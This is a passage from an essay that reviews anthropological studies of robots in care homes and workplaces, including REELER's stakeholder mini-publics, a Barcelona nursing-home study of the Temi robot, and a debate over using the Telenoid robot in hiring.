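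Hasse proposes comparing many cases chosen to be unlike each other. She had seen the value of contrast in UPGEM, her study of physics departments in five countries. The Italian researchers took it for granted that a student with a background in Latin and Greek could go on to study physics. In Denmark this was out of the question. The team recognized that this difference might help explain why women's careers in physics differed between the countries only when they compared the Italian and Danish reports.

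REELER applied the idea to ten cases, from industrial to social robots, and several researchers shared the fieldwork. Hasse argues that if a pattern appears in all ten, it no longer matters much that each case is local. One such pattern was that robot makers tended to present their machines in public as more finished than they were.

The argument is partly convincing, because a pattern found among both building robots and classroom robots probably does not come from anything peculiar to building or teaching. But it could still come from something all the cases share, such as the robots being made mainly in Europe. Ten chosen cases also can't show what share of robot makers exaggerate. Hasse concedes that the patterns might change with more or fewer cases, and that the approach loses some of the detail that comes from a long stay in one place. Readers also have to take much on trust, because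 confidentiality agreements with the companies prevented her from describing the real robots.

### A nursing home near Barcelona

Most of this fieldwork is from the 2010s, and robots have changed since. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) offers a more recent test from outside Hasse's circle. She followed Temi, a mobile robot with a touchscreen, through its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona in 2023, visiting about two days a week for about five hours a day. Thirty residents took part, all women in relatively good health.

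The roboticists spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining hall and came back only twice. After that, the tables and chairs had to stay in place because even small changes could stop the robot, Temi, from finding its way. Ramirez-Nethersole cites de Certeau here, and the dining hall is a good example of a practiced place. The home's fixed seats and mealtimes made Temi's job possible, and the robot gave people a new reason to leave the furniture alone.

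One care worker fixed the robot Temi's faults, supplied lines of dialogue from a distance and rephrased the residents' questions. When she was busy, little happened. One morning she switched Temi on and left the room to see how it would work without her. Within minutes a colleague asked her by walkie-talkie to come and turn it off, because it was following someone around and not responding to commands.

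The weekly music session is the clearest example of a problem that a laboratory test would miss, since Temi would have passed a test of whether it could play music. The woman who led the session used to hold the residents' hands and move them to the rhythm. With Temi there, she could no longer do this because she had to stay beside the robot to operate it, and the home took the robot out.

So the older finding about hidden work holds up well. Ramirez-Nethersole shares much of the Danish researchers' theoretical background, which may have made her quicker to notice such work, and she often helped with the robot herself. She does not claim her results apply to other robots.

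Temi spent most of its time switched off at the back of the room, and one resident thought it had got lost. Seven weeks is too short for a final verdict, since Silbot needed years. Temi's conversation was scripted, and it almost never answered when residents asked it to sing or tell them some good news. Newer language software might handle such requests better, but it would not have freed the music leader's hands. Temi seemed less out of place when residents used it for video calls with their families, and Ramirez-Nethersole suggests giving robots new tasks like this instead of adding them to activities that already work.

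## How can anthropology make the use of robots more responsible?

Hasse wants robot makers to hear from people like the music leader near Barcelona long before a robot arrives. In her 2018 talk in Vienna, "Mini-publics: A new road to responsible robotics", she described a gap between the everyday world of roboticists and that of the care workers, factory workers, farm assistants and teachers whose work the robots change. Because of this gap, she wrote in her abstract for the University of Vienna programme, robots can have consequences that surprise both developers and policymakers. The robots may lower efficiency, make work too complex for anyone to understand, and drive people to "robo-sabotage".

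Research from her circle supports part of this. The feeding robots Nickelsen studied, for example, disrupted the routines they were meant to ease. The evidence for sabotage is weaker. Hasse gives no example of it in her abstract, and the Danish instructors did the opposite by covering for Silbot's mistakes. Their covering for the robot may be a better argument for her proposal, since makers are unlikely to hear about faults that staff quietly make up for.

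### What REELER found

REELER, the project behind the talk, aimed to study and narrow this gap. Researchers from Aarhus, De Montfort University in Britain, the University of Hohenheim in Germany and Ab.Acus in Italy studied how people develop robots, and interviewed the makers and the people whose lives the robots affect. The conference programme announced at least ten cases. The finished study covered 11 types of robot and 13 European countries, with 160 interviews, according to the summary *Periodic Reporting for period 2* in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results.

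The researchers concluded that developers need to work with people beyond the intended users. For example, patients with spinal injuries can use an exoskeleton, a robotic frame, to help them walk, but a nurse has to strap them in. Hasse says in CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life* that designers tended to overlook such effects on nurses. REELER's term "affected stakeholders" covers everyone whose work or life a robot changes, including people who may never see or touch it, such as workers whose jobs disappear because a competitor has automated.

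Ben Vermeulen, the project's economist at Hohenheim, dealt with these distant effects. In his talk at the Vienna workshop, he argued that forecasts of mass unemployment are based mainly on the industries that adopt robots. When he also considered industries that might emerge, he found the outlook for employment much less pessimistic. He conceded that this was speculative, because it depends on jobs in industries that do not exist yet. REELER later built a computer model to compare policies such as a robot tax and a universal basic income.

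The project's main recommendation was to create a new profession. An "alignment expert" would know both social science and technology and would bring affected stakeholders into robot projects. "Alignment" here means fitting a robot to human needs and values that have been researched. The expert would do for a single robot what REELER's anthropologists had done for 11. An expert who visited a ward before the designers had settled on an exoskeleton could tell them about the nurse. It is less clear what would happen if the expert concluded that nobody on the ward needed the robot, particularly if the developer was paying for the advice.

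### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is meant to show what people would think about an issue if they knew more about it and had discussed it with others, whereas an opinion poll records what they think now. Political scientists use the term for several kinds of meeting, from citizens' juries to large citizens' assemblies. newDemocracy's *Forms of Mini-Publics* (2017) describes the standard version, in which organisers choose members at random from the electoral roll or a similar list. The result is legitimate because everyone affected by the issue has an equal chance of taking part.

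REELER changed the mini-public format. In its version, described in REELER's *Mini-Publics*, the organisers first gather a group of affected stakeholders. Experts on robots, or on a field such as healthcare, then give them arguments for and against using robots in that field. The participants discuss the arguments and suggest improvements. Robot developers, funders and policymakers also attend, so they can hear the suggestions directly and respond.

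The team held three of these events. The first, on healthcare, took place in Cambridge in 2017 and was open to anyone interested. Despite much effort to recruit citizens of all kinds, only two dozen people came. For the second, on working life, in Copenhagen in 2018, the team sent out invitations and more than a hundred people took part. Experts were easy to find, but hardly any workers came of their own accord. Some shop-floor workers attended after special invitations, as did union representatives. The third, on agriculture, took place in Hohenheim in 2019 with around 30 participants, mainly international students of the subject.

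REELER counts all three as successes. It reports that the robot makers and the citizens in Cambridge changed their minds about robots and each other. In Hohenheim, students from outside Europe questioned things the robot makers had taken for granted. This is encouraging, but the organisers were judging their own events, partly from participants' feedback, and they do not say which opinions changed or what the participants suggested.

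### A robot in a job interview

A fourth mini-public is documented much more fully. REELER developed it with INSOR, a project led by Johanna Seibt. Mathiasen and Vestergaard (2020) describe it in *Mini-public som metodisk eksperiment i studier af fremtidsteknologier og sociale robotter* ("The mini-public as a methodological experiment in studies of future technologies and social robots"). Mia Krogager Mathiasen, who had earlier studied the baby robots in Svendborg, worked on the method in both projects. Hasse is not an author of the paper, and the data came from Seibt's project.

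INSOR's researchers were testing whether a robot, Ishiguro's Telenoid, could make hiring fairer by standing in for the job applicant. The applicant sat in another room and spoke through the robot, so the interviewer could not see the applicant's age, sex or ethnic background.

One afternoon in November 2018, 53 people came to Godsbanen, a cultural centre in Aarhus. They sat at eight tables, each with a voice recorder and a facilitator who made sure everyone got to speak. Before hearing anything about the subject, they voted online on the use of robots in recruitment. Private codes let the researchers follow changes in each person's answers without knowing anyone's name. An actor playing a company director then interviewed "Lisa", a product designer, through Telenoid.

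After that, short talks alternated with discussions at the tables and further votes. A professor from INSOR explained the experiment. A partner in a women's career network talked about gender bias, and a careers adviser from a trade union doubted that hiring would improve with less personal contact. A technology consultant expected large savings. The last speaker, a parliamentary candidate, said his party had tried blacking out personal details in applications by hand. The work was very slow, but one job went to a highly competent woman near retirement age who would probably not have got an interview otherwise.

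The group's votes did not shift overall. The researchers had thought they might, because earlier work suggested that people often hold extreme views of robots and change them after contact. Individuals may still have changed their votes in opposite directions. The private codes could have been used to check this, but Mathiasen and Vestergaard report only the group result.

The recorded discussions were more informative. People's views of the robot depended largely on whether they expected to be the interviewer or the candidate. People who had experienced or feared discrimination were generally willing to try anonymous interviews. A Muslim woman spoke of employers who turn Muslims away, and an older woman believed her date of birth was keeping her from getting interviews. The recruiters agreed that discrimination happens, and one described clients who refuse to take anyone called Muhammed.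 But most recruiters did not want the robot. They thought it would hide the personal chemistry that a good working relationship depends on, and it would cost them money and require a second room.

Several recruiters had expected the robot to replace the interviewer and save them time. One younger man worried about an employer who would use a machine to hide from applicants. The researchers had designed Telenoid's role to help the applicant, the weaker party in the interview, yet within three hours the participants had thought of ways a robot could serve the employer instead. This is another example of multistability, and the participants noticed it before any company had bought the robot.

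### Working with a robot or next to it

The recruiters and the researchers had different ideas of what the robot was for. Seibt offered an explanation for a similar mismatch at "Working with and alongside Robots", the Vienna workshop that Hasse helped to organise. Working *with* a robot means collaborating on a task as a team, while working *alongside* one means sharing a workplace while each does its own job. The organisers were mainly interested in how people experience the two.

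Using Seibt's classification, researchers break a human action, such as handing someone a tool, into parts and record which of five kinds of simulation the robot carries out for each part. They can then describe what the robot does without writing that it "plans" or "sees". Next, they look at the interaction from the perspectives of the person dealing with the robot, someone else involved, and an outside observer. Seibt predicted that for some kinds of simulation, a robot that its designers see as a teammate will feel to the worker like a machine nearby. If she is right, asking designers whether their robot is collaborative would be a poor way to learn what working with it is like.

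The philosopher Anika Fiebich offered another classification at the workshop, with three scales: how complex the coordinated behaviour is, how much thinking it requires, and how much feeling it involves. A human team might score high on all three, while a person and a robot carrying a table could coordinate well with little shared thought or feeling.

Both classifications are the speakers' own. Neither the programme nor the abstract of *Working with and Alongside Robots* (Seibt, Borggreen and colleagues, 2018), the workshop's paper in the proceedings, connects Hasse with either of them. The distinction still suits her argument, because it describes more precisely one way makers and workers can misunderstand each other.

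### Seibt's alternative

Seibt also proposes a way to make robots more responsibly, which she calls Integrative Social Robotics. It starts from a dilemma named after David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects, and by the time people know them, the technology is hard to change. Seibt thinks social robots make this worse because people lack good terms for describing what happens between a person and a robot, so they struggle to evaluate it, and without an evaluation they cannot regulate it sensibly.

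She proposes that humanities researchers work on a robot from the start. Philosophers clarify the concepts and values involved, while other researchers study the same planned use through experiments and interviews. INSOR had 25 researchers from 11 disciplines. The method also includes the rule that "social robots may only do what humans should but cannot do", as the abstract in the University of Vienna proceedings puts it. Telenoid's role in hiring seems to meet this rule, because interviewers should ignore an applicant's age and sex but can't reliably do so when the applicant is sitting in front of them.

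Hasse's mini-public is a procedure with no such rule, so its members could decide that a robot should replace a nurse. Seibt's approach can rule that out in advance, but somebody has to decide what humans should do and what they cannot do. The recruiters in Aarhus would not have agreed that interviewers should do without seeing people. So Seibt's rule needs a discussion like the one Hasse's method provides, which may be why the two projects could work together.

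Another event in Vienna shows how the approaches differ in practice. Engineers in a Danish project called SMOOTH were developing robots to carry things and guide residents in a home for older people. According to Robophilosophy 2018's *Workshops*, they were already working closely with the home's staff on practical functions but had not yet decided on the robots' shape and movements. At the conference, specialists in design, ethics, interaction and the psychology of ageing gave short talks, and the audience discussed the therapeutic, cultural and ethical significance of the remaining choices. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, a later paper on the project by researchers from several disciplines, describes a "light" version of Seibt's method and discusses what each of its principles would mean in practice.

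The staff advised on what the robots should do, while academics discussed what the robots would mean for the residents. In a mini-public, the staff could have discussed both.

Researchers who join a robot project also risk losing their critical distance from it. De Pagter (2023), who worked on ethics within a project to "democratize" collaborative robots, concluded that such approaches should give more attention to the role of ethical criticism.

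### Does taking part change anything?

REELER's mini-publics do not meet newDemocracy's standard. The participants were volunteers or invited guests, and REELER could not pay them for their time, which makes it harder for shift workers to attend. The Aarhus organisers advertised the event and approached people and groups who they thought would have different interests in it, rather than choosing participants at random.

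Mathiasen and Vestergaard reply that they were using the mini-public as a research method. They also draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, who defined a public as the people affected by decisions they cannot directly influence. On that view, an electoral roll is a poor way to choose participants, because it would rarely produce anyone who eats with the help of a robot. The reply works if the aim is to discover what designers have missed, since one nurse is enough to point out that somebody must strap on the exoskeleton, but not if the aim is to find out what the public wants. REELER hopes that mini-publics can help citizens contribute to parliamentary debate, which would require a more representative group.

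The organisers also choose the speakers and the questions. REELER describes the information it gave participants as unbiased, but in Aarhus the afternoon began with the researchers' own robot and a talk by one of their professors. Inviting a sceptical union adviser was a good precaution, though, and the recruiters evidently felt free to dislike the idea.

It is harder to tell whether designers act on what they hear. REELER names no robot that changed because of a mini-public, either in its account of the three events or in its final report. After the Aarhus event, a newspaper and several organisations' newsletters covered the subject, and INSOR began working with the municipality's employment services. These are real results, but they concern research and publicity rather than the design of Telenoid.

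The best evidence that industry uses REELER's work concerns a different tool, social drama, in which roboticists act out scenes, for instance as an old person in a care home. CORDIS reports that a major German technology firm has taken it up, but doesn't name the firm or any product. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, written by researchers who took part in a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, credits REELER with helping to initiate steps towards responsible robots.

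The record may be thin partly because REELER's mini-publics were about whole fields, such as healthcare or agriculture. No developer came with an unfinished robot and a duty to respond to the suggestions. A mini-public on SMOOTH's robots, held while their design could still change, would have been a better test. The developers could have published which suggestions they adopted and why they rejected the others.

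Hasse presented mini-publics as part of a "distributed responsibility" for the ethical and social effects of robots. According to CORDIS's statement of REELER's aims, roboticists, affected stakeholders and policymakers would share this responsibility. The danger is that each group can then blame the others when something goes wrong. At the same conference, the philosopher Vincent Müller took the simpler view that the makers of machines have an obligation to contribute to the overall good and that no special ethics for machines is needed.

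Hasse can reply that she means the work of foreseeing problems, which no engineer can do alone. Who is responsible for harm afterwards is a separate question. A nurse who attends a mini-public may help foresee problems, but it would be unfair to blame her if the exoskeleton later injures a patient. The short conference text does not draw this distinction, and without it a company could use a mini-public to deflect blame by claiming that the people affected had their say. It could use an alignment expert's advice in the same way unless the project's leaders remained responsible for what they did with that advice.

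Aarhus University lists Hasse's more recent project on chatbots as "Socratic ignorance in working with generative AI chatbots", a title that recalls Socrates's awareness of how little he knew. In her Aarhus interview, she counts AI among the technologies that become part of how people learn. Many students were using chatbots before their teachers had any say, so research on them has to begin with people who already use them.
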